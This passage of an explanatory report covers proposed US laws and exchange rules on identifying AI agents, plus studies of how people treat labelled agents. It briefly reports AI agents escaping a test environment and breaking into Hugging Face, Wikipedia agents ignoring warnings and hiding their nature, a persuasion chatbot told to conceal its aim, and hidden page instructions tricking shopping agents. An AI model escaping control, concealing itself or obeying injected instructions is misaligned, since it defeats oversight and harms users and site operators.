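That second ban might apply to an assistant like Comet's. Amazon would not need to show that Perplexity had accessed its servers, because the ban is about concealment. Perplexity could reply that declining to send a special string isn't the same as pretending to be human, and that a human was in fact shopping. Either side might win, but the case would at least be about identification.

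The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could also sue. The bill does not authorize the FTC to write regulations, so the agency couldn't use it to settle where a bot should state its purpose.

Both bills ask for a "valid and accurate" user-agent string but don't require a signature, so websites still have no way to check the string. The bills add a penalty for lying, which should matter to a large company with a reputation and a legal department. It will matter much less to the scrapers publishers complain about most, which are anonymous, operate from abroad, and send their traffic through thousands of hijacked home devices.

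### Publishers against the civil liberties groups

News organizations that backed the New York bill say that more than 50 percent of traffic on some news sites is non-human and that they pay for the extra servers to handle it, according to Government Technology. Publishers also object to how AI companies use their articles. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said in the News/Media Alliance's statement on the federal bill that these companies use disguised bots to take journalism and build products that "directly compete with us".

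The Alliance calls disclosure a first step towards a market for news content. A publisher that knows which company is visiting, and why, can offer it a license. It can also admit a search crawler that sends it readers and refuse one that collects training data. If it can't tell them apart, it has to admit or block both. This is the best reason to ask for purpose as well as identity. But a stated purpose is only a promise, and a signature would show which company made the promise, not what the company later did with the text.

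EFF and 17 other organizations signed a letter asking Hochul to veto the New York bill. Their main objection is that some useful automated visitors have to be anonymous. The Markup, a nonprofit news site, investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. The Markup's crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that Amazon would show them what it shows customers. The news organization ProPublica used a tool that simulated an ordinary Amazon shopper and found that the site steered people to more expensive products. EFF adds that security researchers scan the web for threats anonymously, and that its tracker blocker, Privacy Badger, depends on anonymous crawling.

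These examples show why an honest user-agent string can defeat an investigation: a shop that recognizes the investigator can show it different results. They are stronger objections to H.R. 9915, which covers Amazon, than to the bill that the letter opposes, which covers only news sites and would still have let The Markup visit Amazon while identifying itself as Firefox. Even under H.R. 9915, The Markup's crawlers would break the first ban only if they were likely to burden the site's technical or commercial operation. Amazon's lawyers could argue that a damaging news story is such a burden, and a small newsroom might not want to risk a judge agreeing.

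The objection to the subpoenas applies to New York's bill. A newspaper could learn who is behind an anonymous crawler without first showing a court any misconduct or injury. Martinez and colleagues note that nothing in the bill seems to restrict what the newspaper then does with the name. It could send a threatening letter or bring a different claim. A researcher studying how newspapers cover an election, or a reporter looking into a rival's website, would have good reason to worry. Requiring some evidence of harm before the clerk issues the subpoena would answer much of this objection, and it would be a small burden on publishers in the cases they describe, where millions of visits strain servers.

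EFF also argues that unmasking crawlers won't relieve overloaded servers, but that narrow technical measures would. A site can limit how many pages any visitor loads in a minute without knowing who the visitor is. This works on a careless crawler with one address, but works badly when an operator spreads a million requests over 100,000 home internet connections, because each connection then loads only ten pages. Such an operator is also unlikely to send an accurate user-agent string, so the bills would not reliably solve the problem either.

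### Identification in exchange for access

The New York and federal bills would help websites recognize agents but would not limit what the websites do next. If H.R. 9915 had been law in 2025 and had applied to Comet, Perplexity would have had to identify its assistant, and Amazon would have blocked it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would offer agents something in return for identifying themselves. Warner published a draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, when the Senate referred it to the commerce committee.

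The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (June 2026 draft) would give users of a large online platform the right to appoint an agent to act for them there. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface through which agents can shop, post or change settings "on the same terms as a user". An agent would get no more access than its user has.

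Suppose Maya's marketplace is that large. KettleFinder's provider first registers with the FTC, which may let it do so by declaring that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Maya authorizes the agent for a limited set of tasks, and the agent connects through the interface. The FTC's rules would have to ensure that the marketplace can verify that the request is on her behalf, and that she can easily withdraw her permission. The marketplace would thus learn who is responsible for the agent and whether its user consented. A signed request shows only who is responsible, and a user-agent string doesn't reliably show either.

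The agent would also have duties to Maya that she couldn't sign away. It could not benefit itself to her detriment or use her data for advertising. It would have to keep a real-time record of what it does for her and show it to her on request, so if it bought the wrong kettle, she could look up when and how that happened.

The marketplace could refuse the agent if the provider hadn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if Maya had withdrawn her consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed its privacy and security standards, but it would have to file those standards with the FTC for publication. It would have to report each refusal to the FTC and explain it to the provider. The provider could appeal to the FTC and would have fourteen days to fix the problem, though the draft brackets that number as provisional.

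Platforms could charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost and risk. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection, so it couldn't give its own shopping assistant a faster connection than it gives a competitor such as KettleFinder.

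The introduced bill keeps the main structure of the June draft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It still pairs the right to appoint an agent with open interfaces, duties to the user and registration with the FTC, and certified agents are still presumed to comply. On July 16, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI reported on July 21 that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. Warner cited the incident when he introduced the bill that day.

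A registry would not have stopped those agents, because they broke in without asking for access. The incident is still relevant because an interface that platforms must open to outside software gives attackers another target. Davis Wright Tremaine raises this risk but also notes that the bill lets platforms set security conditions and shut out malicious agents. A separate interface with its own checks may even be safer than the present arrangement, in which agents use the same interface as customers and look like them.

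| | New York bill | H.R. 9915 | AI AGENT Act (details from the June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sites does it cover? | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website or online service | Platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers |
| What must an agent disclose? | Its product name, version, company and purpose | Its identity and purpose | Its provider's registration and its user's authorization |
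| May a site refuse an agent that complies? | Yes, for any reason | Yes, for any reason | Only on limited grounds, and the provider can appeal a refusal on security or privacy grounds |
| Who enforces it? | The state attorney general | The FTC and the states | The FTC |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $15,000 a day per violation | Up to $53,000 per violation | FTC fines, with each affected user counting as a violation |
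| How far has it got? | Awaiting the governor on October 13, 2026 | Referred to a House committee in July 2026 | Referred to a Senate committee in July 2026 |

### Where the access bill falls short

The AI AGENT Act would not have decided the dispute over Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. The Act would require Amazon to provide an interface for registered agents, which Perplexity could use. But if Perplexity kept sending Comet through the ordinary website, Amazon's terms of service would still apply and the questions in the lawsuit would remain open.

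Registration would also burden people who build their own agents. Under the June draft, a user who runs an agent only for herself counts as a provider. If Maya writes a small program to reorder coffee from a large marketplace, she would have to register with a federal agency before using the interface. She might complete a self-declaration in ten minutes, but the easier it is to complete, the less the marketplace learns from it. South's criticism of registries that let any program enroll itself would apply until the FTC or a certifier had examined her entry.

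The bill doesn't settle who pays when an authorized agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. A hidden instruction on a seller's page could also trick an agent into a purchase. In both cases, the marketplace would have checked the registration and consent correctly, but the user would still dispute the charge. The June draft directs the FTC and other agencies to develop proposals on losses from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes.

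### Refusing an agent that has given its name

In the United States, a website generally has no duty to admit an agent, however well the agent identifies itself. After the Ninth Circuit's decision, a site may have trouble using hacking law against the developer of a tool like Comet, but it can still block the agent by technical means and forbid its use in the site's terms of service.

A site can have decent reasons to refuse agents. They may load pages far faster than people, and some will use stolen logins. Many sites also rely on income from advertising that agents ignore. Davis Wright Tremaine expects agents that serve only their users to disregard ads and offers designed for impulse purchases, and to look for the best price. A shop that relies on such offers for its profit loses money even when the agent is honest.

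The last reason, that agents ignore ads, is the least attractive to customers. If Maya ignored the ads herself, the shop would have no ground for turning her away, and her agent is only doing the same thing more reliably. A platform may also refuse outside agents because it wants to sell or promote its own. Neither the user-agent string nor the error page reveals the motive for a refusal. Pattison and colleagues' complaint about secret blocking is strongest here, because a user who sees only a slow page can't tell whether the site is protecting her account or its advertising.

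How much a refusal matters depends on the size of the site. If a shop with two employees blocks every agent, Maya can buy the kettle elsewhere, and the shop doesn't have to review security reports from unfamiliar providers. If a marketplace with 50 million customers blocks every agent, hers can't reach many of the sellers she wants to compare. Under Warner's bill, sites below a certain threshold could still refuse agents for any reason. This makes sense, though the exact number is arbitrary.

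A provider would still have to weigh registering its agent against disguising it. KettleFinder would gain a secure connection and a right to appeal, but it would have to meet the duties to users and pay the platform's fees. A provider that makes its money by selling data about shoppers could avoid both by continuing to send Chrome's user-agent string. The platform would still have to detect that provider by its behavior, but it could be stricter with unidentified software once honest providers had another way to connect.

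## How people treat labeled agents, and why operators may hide them

A provider deciding whether to disguise its agent has to guess how much an honest label would disadvantage the agent. Websites can refuse a labeled agent, and people can treat it worse, for example by hanging up on it or leaving its work unread. To measure how much of this the label causes, researchers have to show people the same behavior with and without the label. Comparing bots with people isn't enough, because bots usually do different work.

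### A sales call and a game from 2019

The best-known field experiment is *Machines vs. Humans*, which the marketing professor Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a tightly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls offered loan renewals, according to Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026).

A chatbot that didn't disclose that it was a bot was as effective at selling as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Some were rude to it, according to the Fox School of Business (2020), where Luo teaches.

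The loss was smaller when customers had experience with AI and when the bot disclosed its identity later in the call. A company in the EU can no longer use late disclosure to protect its sales, because the AI Act requires disclosure by the first interaction.

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against either a person or a bot. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half the players were told accurately which they were playing, and the rest were misinformed. This let the researchers separate the effect of playing a bot from the effect of believing one's partner is a bot.

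People cooperated with the program in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for human partners. But players who believed they were facing a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which canceled the program's advantage. The gap between players who believed this and those who didn't wasn't significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and persisted, although the program kept rewarding cooperation. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made practically no difference.

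Both experiments are at least seven years old, so few participants can have had much experience with capable AI. A label may mean something different to people who use such AI every day.

### Newer experiments disagree

In all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, didn't prevent the loss of trust. Even people who often used AI themselves trusted those who disclosed it less.

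These experiments are about people who admit to using AI, which is closer to the case of the finance manager whose agent drafts her emails than to that of an agent with its own account. Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust someone who discloses AI help less than they trust an AI agent that does the same task alone, because they can't tell who is responsible for what. If so, a manager who adds "written with AI" to her emails may lose more trust than she would by letting a labeled agent send them.

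Programmers have reacted less consistently. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. This penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports both findings and then tests the label at Microsoft, where nearly everyone uses AI. In late 2025, 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each review, the study randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author was described as junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the result rules out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. Engineers did rate identical code as worse when they were told a junior colleague had written it.

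Some engineers may have overlooked the AI label, since the researchers didn't check whether each one noticed it. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment with a similar result. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label made no statistically supported difference. More complex code did make developers accept more incorrect revisions.

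Labeling a chatbot as AI also did not change how well it persuaded people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

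The plain label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to one, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Luo's customers were answering the phone, so they had more reason to expect a person.

Even a label that surprises people may matter little if they can't tell what the bot did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) formed groups of three people and a programmed player labeled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put in a shared pot, which grew by half and was then divided equally. Among the 236 people studied, any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens. Players saw only the group's total, so they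 couldn't reward or punish the AI in particular.

An agent's behavior can also affect how people treat it. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, which *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* calls the "machine penalty." In that study, agents built on language models overcame the penalty by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. *When Trust Collides* (2025) still found that a partner's declared identity changed how players cooperated, but the experiment had only 30 players, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies.

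People also treat a machine better if they know that a person benefits from its success. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested this with 1,198 people. Participants were more generous and returned more favors when a human would receive the machine's earnings than when nobody would. A label that names the person behind an agent might therefore lead to better treatment than one that says only "AI". For example, when Maya's agent haggles over a table, sellers may be kinder to it if they know Maya keeps the savings.

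These results suggest that people penalize a labeled agent most when they expected a human and can act on the surprise, and little when they already know they are dealing with AI or use it every day. Schilke and Reimann's finding that frequent users also penalized disclosure doesn't fit this account well. They suggest that the penalty could be smaller in workplaces that accept AI use, so the habits of the people around a reviewer may matter more than the reviewer's own.

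### Merge rates can't isolate the label

Code-hosting sites have far more data than any experiment, but people and bots submit different work there. Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021), in *Bots Don’t Mind Waiting, Do They?*, counted 20.6 million pull requests on GitHub from January 2019 to May 2020. Projects merged 72.53% of those from people and 37.38% of those from bots. People took an average of 14 minutes to merge a person's pull request and about ten hours to merge a bot's.

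This large gap may not reflect prejudice. Most of the bots' pull requests updated outdated components, while people's were more varied, and Wyrich and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain the whole gap. Some bots also close their own pull requests when a newer update makes them obsolete, and these count as unmerged although nobody rejected them.

The gap was much smaller in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and 91.0% of people's. This comparison is better controlled because, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), it matched the agent's pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects. The difference therefore can't be due to the author's reputation, but it could be due to the code, since people may give an agent different tasks from the ones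 they keep.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at where the gap arises in pull requests that make software faster. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's in the same projects. Of those approved, 95% of the agents' and 96% of people's were merged. In one project, crewAI, others approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones.

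Part of the overall gap reflects who has permission to merge code, which has little to do with labels. In the same data, projects merged 61% of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, usually because the author could merge them. They merged only 12% of unapproved agent pull requests.

Many agent pull requests get no visible human reaction. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 84% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews only from other agents, though some maintainers may have read them without commenting. Acceptance rates also differ greatly between agents, which a general dislike of AI can't explain. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accepted 83% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 45% of those from GitHub's Copilot, a far wider gap than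 the one between Claude Code and people.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies of one widely used collection of records disagree even on whether the effect on acceptance is positive or negative, depending on which agents and projects they include.

Reviewers report stricter standards for AI. Of the 239 practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block an AI's pull request, while 19.4% would block a person's. About twice as many would pause a review of an AI's pull request as of a person's because they didn't know who was responsible for the code.

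A survey can exaggerate such differences by asking about them directly. When *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked about reorganizations of existing code that had passed automated tests, 146 respondents were less willing to accept one from an AI than from a person, and 21 were more willing. But the question about AI always came second and also asked about extra human explanation, so the study treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with an AI's code but, like the developers in Singh's experiment, end up judging it much as they would a person's.

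### Two agents on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including a competent summary of Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* says volunteers who check new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6.

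TomWikiAssist soon replied that it was an AI agent, built with Claude and the agent program OpenClaw. It added the notice "This account is operated by an AI agent" to its user page and took responsibility for checking its sources. An editor blocked the account. Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch, and its bot policy allows administrators to block any bot that runs without approval.

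Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and named the person who it said was its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, and nobody knew whether the name was right. The agent then posted a complaint about a human editor's conduct and lost the ability to edit even its own talk page. On a blog, it called the block "fair" but described the editors who had questioned it as hostile.

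On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made AI-written edits to a range of articles through other people's home internet connections, ignored warnings, and never disclosed what it was. It stopped editing, and Wikipedia blocked it too.

Wikipedia editors had flagged TomWikiAssist's writing before it disclosed anything, so the case doesn't show that they punished it for honesty. Still, disclosure gained it very little, since both accounts were blocked and the one that had explained itself also faced more questions. Editors caught both because of how the accounts wrote and behaved, so an agent that wrote better and worked at a human pace might still be editing.

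English Wikipedia tightened its rules the same month. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, and Information Age, citing 404 Media, gives the vote as 40 to 2. The earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch, and the new guideline also bars AI-generated text from existing articles. Editors may still use a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing if a person reviews them and the model adds no content.

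An agent that discloses that it wrote a paragraph now admits to a violation, however good the paragraph is. There may be sound reasons for the ban, but under it the operator of a writing agent gains nothing by labeling the agent's work. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia has also warned editors by default when they paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot. The warning should catch some careless people, but it won't catch an agent that sends its text directly to MediaWiki, because the check is part of the editing page that people use.

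### When hiding pays

Suppose a company uses an agent to make sales calls and earns an average of $50 a call when customers think they are talking to a person. If disclosure reduced sales as much as it did in Luo's experiment, each labeled call would earn about $10, or about $40 less. Suppose also that the company has a 2% chance of being caught each time it hides the label, and that the penalty is $1,000.

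Let L be the loss from the label, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty. An operator who cares only about money will hide the label if

L > p × F

Here the expected penalty, p × F, is 2% of $1,000, or $20 a call. Hiding the label saves the company $40 a call, for an expected net gain of $20. Over 1,000 calls, the company would save $40,000, be caught about twenty times, and pay about $20,000 in penalties.

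Anyone who wants the company to disclose can make hiding riskier or the label less costly.

| Change | Saved by hiding | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $20 | Hide |
| The chance of being caught rises to 5% | $40 | $50 | Disclose |
| The penalty rises to $2,500 | $40 | $50 | Disclose |
| Labeled agents get a benefit worth $25 | $15 | $20 | Disclose |
| The chance rises to 3%, and the benefit is worth $12 | $28 | $30 | Disclose |

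Better verification makes hidden agents more likely to be caught, but only if it applies to accounts without a label. A signature proves that a labeled agent is genuine but doesn't expose an unsigned one. A marketplace could ask every account to either register as an agent or confirm that a person is using it, which would catch more hidden agents but burden every human user. It could also rely on detection software, but it would then wrongly accuse some human users, and higher penalties would make each mistake more harmful.

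A legislature can easily raise the penalty, but that works only if the penalty is enforced. At a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty of up to $2,500 that lawyers expected under California's bot law would be enough in this example. But with no publicly known case in seven years, a seller might put the chance at 0.1%, which makes the expected penalty $2.50. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million, or more for the largest companies, can't be compared directly with the $40 in this example, because a fine would cover far more than one call. A provider that stood to lose €1 million by disclosing would still gain by hiding if it put the chance of a €15 million fine below about 6.7%.

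Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when someone else revealed a person's AI use. If being caught also costs the company $1,500 in lost business, its expected cost of hiding rises from $20 to $50, and disclosure becomes cheaper than hiding. They suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that the threat of exposure can motivate people to follow a disclosure rule if it is strictly enforced, for example with AI detectors. That depends on detectors that work, and the threat is weaker for anonymous sellers, who have little reputation to lose because they can open new accounts.

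A benefit for labeled agents can give operators a reason to label them even if nobody can catch the unlabeled ones, provided it outweighs all the disadvantages of the label. Wikipedia's bot right does this for some operators by letting their bots edit faster. But a benefit can also attract people who would misuse the label, such as a vandal who wants it to hide damage. A platform can give a faster connection to any agent that identifies itself, but should reduce scrutiny only for agents that someone has checked.

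The $40 is the least certain number in the calculation. A political campaign like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment would lose practically nothing by labeling its chatbot as AI, so even a tiny risk of a fine makes labeling the better choice. But it would lose half its persuasive effect by disclosing the chatbot's instructions, so it has an incentive to comply with a law that requires an AI label while concealing what the chatbot is trying to do. At the other extreme, if a website refuses all agents, an operator that labels its agent loses the whole value of the visit. Perplexity, which declined to identify its assistant to Amazon, could expect to lose that much by identifying it.

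Some operators don't make this calculation. They disclose because they think it is right, or fail to disclose by accident. The formula also assumes that operators know numbers nobody has measured. A company that has heard about the 80% drop in sales may conceal its chatbot even if its customers wouldn't have minded.

### Whether labeled agents deserve the penalty

Some of the worse treatment is justified. An agent can produce pull requests much faster than people can read them, and the person who submits one may not understand it, so a maintainer who asks for more evidence is protecting the project. The label can also improve the work that follows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants searched and verified more, and repaired code better, when they knew a machine had generated it.

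Luo's experiment measured purchases, not whether the loans were good for the people who took them. A customer who hung up on a persuasive machine may have avoided a loan she didn't need. People are also entitled to prefer talking to people, even if that reduces a company's sales.

In these experiments the machine behaved the same with and without the label, so the penalty can't have been a response to worse behavior. Customers in Luo's study thought the disclosed bot knew less, though it was the same bot. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who cooperated less with bots also tended to earn less, so their distrust may have cost them money. The penalty can also fall on the person using the agent, as when a seller refuses to deal with Maya's agent and Maya doesn't get her table.

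This reply is convincing about a bot whose quality people can see for themselves. It is weaker about code, because a reviewer often can't tell good work from bad without studying it for an hour. Reviewers can then reasonably rely on what agents' work is usually like, even if this is unfair to a particular patch. But "AI" is too broad a category to judge by, because projects accept Codex's pull requests nearly twice as often as Copilot's. A label that named the model and the operator would let reviewers be strict with the agents whose past work had been poor.

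Asking for more evidence is also fairer than refusing or marking down identical work, because a good patch can still get through. But it takes honest operators extra time, so even a deserved penalty gives them a reason to leave the label off. The Linux kernel's maintainers encountered this problem when contributors who had admitted using AI faced extra scrutiny. A project that checks labeled patches more carefully should check a random share of the unlabeled ones just as carefully, so that leaving off the label doesn't guarantee an easier review.

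## Who controls the label and the filter

The maintainers of a software project control the review, so they can check some unlabeled patches, but contributors decide whether to add the label. Control over what people see of an agent's work is often split like this, and even an accurate label is little use to reviewers if someone else decides which labeled work to hide.

### Four powers

Control over the label and the filter involves four powers: applying the label, deciding who can see it, hiding the actions that carry it, and bringing hidden actions back into view, either for one person or for everyone. The first two powers may belong to the same party or to different ones.

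If the finance department filters its agent's labeled changes out of the morning list, the reviewer can find the bad merge only by switching the filter off. She needs a log that still holds the change, a filter control she has permission to use, and some reason to suspect that the list is incomplete.

| Where the agent acts | Who applies the label? | Who sees it? | Who hides actions by it? | Who can bring them back? |
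|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | The bot's operator, after the community approves the account | Anyone who looks at recent changes | MediaWiki by default, and any reader who changes the settings | Any reader, until MediaWiki purges the entries |
| Social networks | The operator, the platform or, on Bluesky, a labeler | Usually any reader, sometimes only on the profile | Mostly readers, one account at a time | The reader who hid them |
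| Websites that agents visit | The agent's provider or operator | The website, but not its other visitors | The website, by refusing the agent | Nobody, because a refused action never took effect |
| A company's own agent dashboard | The company or the dashboard's maker | Staff to whom the company gives access | The company's administrators | The administrators, and an auditor with enough access |

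Wikipedia spreads these powers most widely. Ana can flag her bot's edits, but she can't stop a stranger from ticking a box to see them. On a company dashboard, one administrator may hold all four powers. Chan and colleagues note that a business that runs agents for its users may "monitor, modify, or filter" the information inside its own systems. Modifying is the most dangerous of these, because filtering leaves the record intact for someone else to find.

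### Orders on financial exchanges

Financial exchanges use a fifth arrangement, in which the label is mainly for the overseer. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 futures contracts, which are agreements to trade something later at a price set now. She can type the order and send it whole, or she can enter it into software that splits it into 200 smaller orders and decides when to send each one.

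Since June 2011, CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, has required every electronic order to carry a tag showing whether a person or software entered it, according to its *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012). Under the *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), the trader's single order is manual and the 200 smaller ones are automated, although she decided to sell. If she enters some orders by hand and software generates others for her, each order gets its own tag. A team that runs an automated system may use its team ID only for automated orders, and any order typed by hand must carry the ID of the person who typed it.

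Germany's High Frequency Trading Act, which came into force in May 2013, required more detail. From April 1, 2014, orders had to carry an identifier for any algorithms involved in creating them, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges at Center of HFT Debate*. *Algo Flagging* (2014), guidance from the German derivatives exchange Eurex, lists seven features of an order that software might set: the product, whether to buy or sell, the size, the type of order, the price limit, the exchange and the timing. If software sets any of them without a person, the firm has to identify the whole chain of automated steps as one algorithm. If the firm changes a step in a way that alters the algorithm's behavior, the algorithm needs a new identifier.

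That last rule would be useful for AI agents, whose operators can replace the model without changing the account name. But it would be harder to apply, because Eurex defines an algorithm as a well-defined sequence of instructions, and nobody can write out the sequence by which a language model decides to merge two suppliers. The operator could still issue a new identifier whenever it changes the model, instructions or tools.

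The German identifiers can also fail to trace an order between firms. A broker that only forwards an order from a client's software passes on the client's identifier. But if the broker's own software changes the price limit, the broker must send only its own. The exchange then knows which algorithm last changed the order but may not know which one started it. A log that names only the finance agent's merging tool has the same gap.

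*Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as MiFID II, extended similar flags to exchanges across the EU. Under Article 48(10), an exchange must be able to identify the orders generated by algorithmic trading, the algorithms that created them and the people who initiated them. According to *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, algorithmic trading includes the use of software that only manages an order after a person submits it.

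### Who sees the flags and what they are for

CME receives the tag with each order. Its regulators can also demand the electronic audit trail, which the clearing firm (the firm that guarantees the trader's access) must keep, or have someone else keep, for at least five years. In the EU, exchanges receive the flags and must give them to national authorities on request.

The public gets much less information. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2023), an ordinary share exchange has to publish the combined orders at the best prices before a trade, without any flag for algorithms. After the trade, it publishes an "ALGO" flag if the trade resulted from algorithmic trading, but not the name of the firm or the algorithm.

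This timing protects firms from much of the penalty that labeling brings elsewhere. The public flag appears only once a trade is complete, so a trader who dislikes dealing with machines can't use it to avoid one. A firm that flags its orders honestly therefore loses far less than a company whose chatbot is identified as a bot at the start of a sales call.

Eurex published its guidance a few weeks before the German identifiers became compulsory, so the guidance explains what supervisors hoped to do with them rather than what they achieved. Surveillance staff had been receiving data too aggregated to break down. Firms were reluctant to explain their strategies, and knowledge of a strategy was spread among several employees. Abusive intent was also hard to prove when a machine had placed the orders. The identifiers were supposed to help staff trace an effect on the market to its cause.

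Suppose 5,000 orders appear and vanish within a minute, and the price jumps. If each order carries an algorithm identifier, surveillance staff can check whether one algorithm sent them all. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, can then require the firm to describe the strategy and its limits, and can prohibit the strategy if necessary, according to BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014). The identifier doesn't prove wrongdoing by the firm, but it lets BaFin ask about a particular algorithm.

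An Oxford thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), disputes some of the thinking behind the EU's rules. It argues that algorithmic trading has not meaningfully increased the risk of market manipulation. If so, one reason for the flags is weaker than supervisors thought, though supervisors would still need to trace accidents. The thesis also disputes that simple algorithms for carrying out orders are less risky than others. That supports flagging software that only splits an order, and it gives companies a reason to be cautious about hiding their simplest agents first.

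National supervisors have also applied the rules differently. In 2026 ESMA issued a briefing on where they had diverged, including on the meaning of "algorithm" and "algorithmic trading". If experts need guidance on those terms after years of using them, a law that requires a label on every "AI agent" will need many worked examples like Eurex's.

ESMA has also had to decide which public flags to keep. In 2024 it proposed deleting several that described other features of a trade. Firms rarely used some of them, and their accuracy was in doubt. A few respondents objected that investors would lose useful information. ESMA kept the ALGO flag.

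### Punishing a false flag

Under the German act, an exchange's disciplinary committee could reprimand a firm, fine it up to €250,000 or ban it for up to 30 trading days for breaking rules meant to keep trading orderly. The flagging requirement is part of the exchange's rules, so these penalties should apply to breaches of it. The committee can punish a firm for negligence in flagging, whereas a prosecutor under California's bot law has to prove an intent to mislead.

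CME's 2020 notice relies partly on clearing firms, which must check with their clients that the tag is correct and act if they know, or should know, that it is wrong. The notice sets no fine, but it gives a second business a reason to care whether the tag is accurate. Maximum fines and written duties don't show how often firms misreport or how often exchanges catch them, but a false tag on an exchange at least puts an identifiable member at risk.

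### Giving AI agents an overseer

Chan and colleagues propose three measures that would give overseers of AI agents some of the same information. An identifier shows that an agent took part in an exchange and may also show which one. It can come with an "agent card" that lists, for example, the agent's goals, its test results and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can stop some of them. Activity logs record what the agent received and did, so that investigators can later work out what caused a problem.

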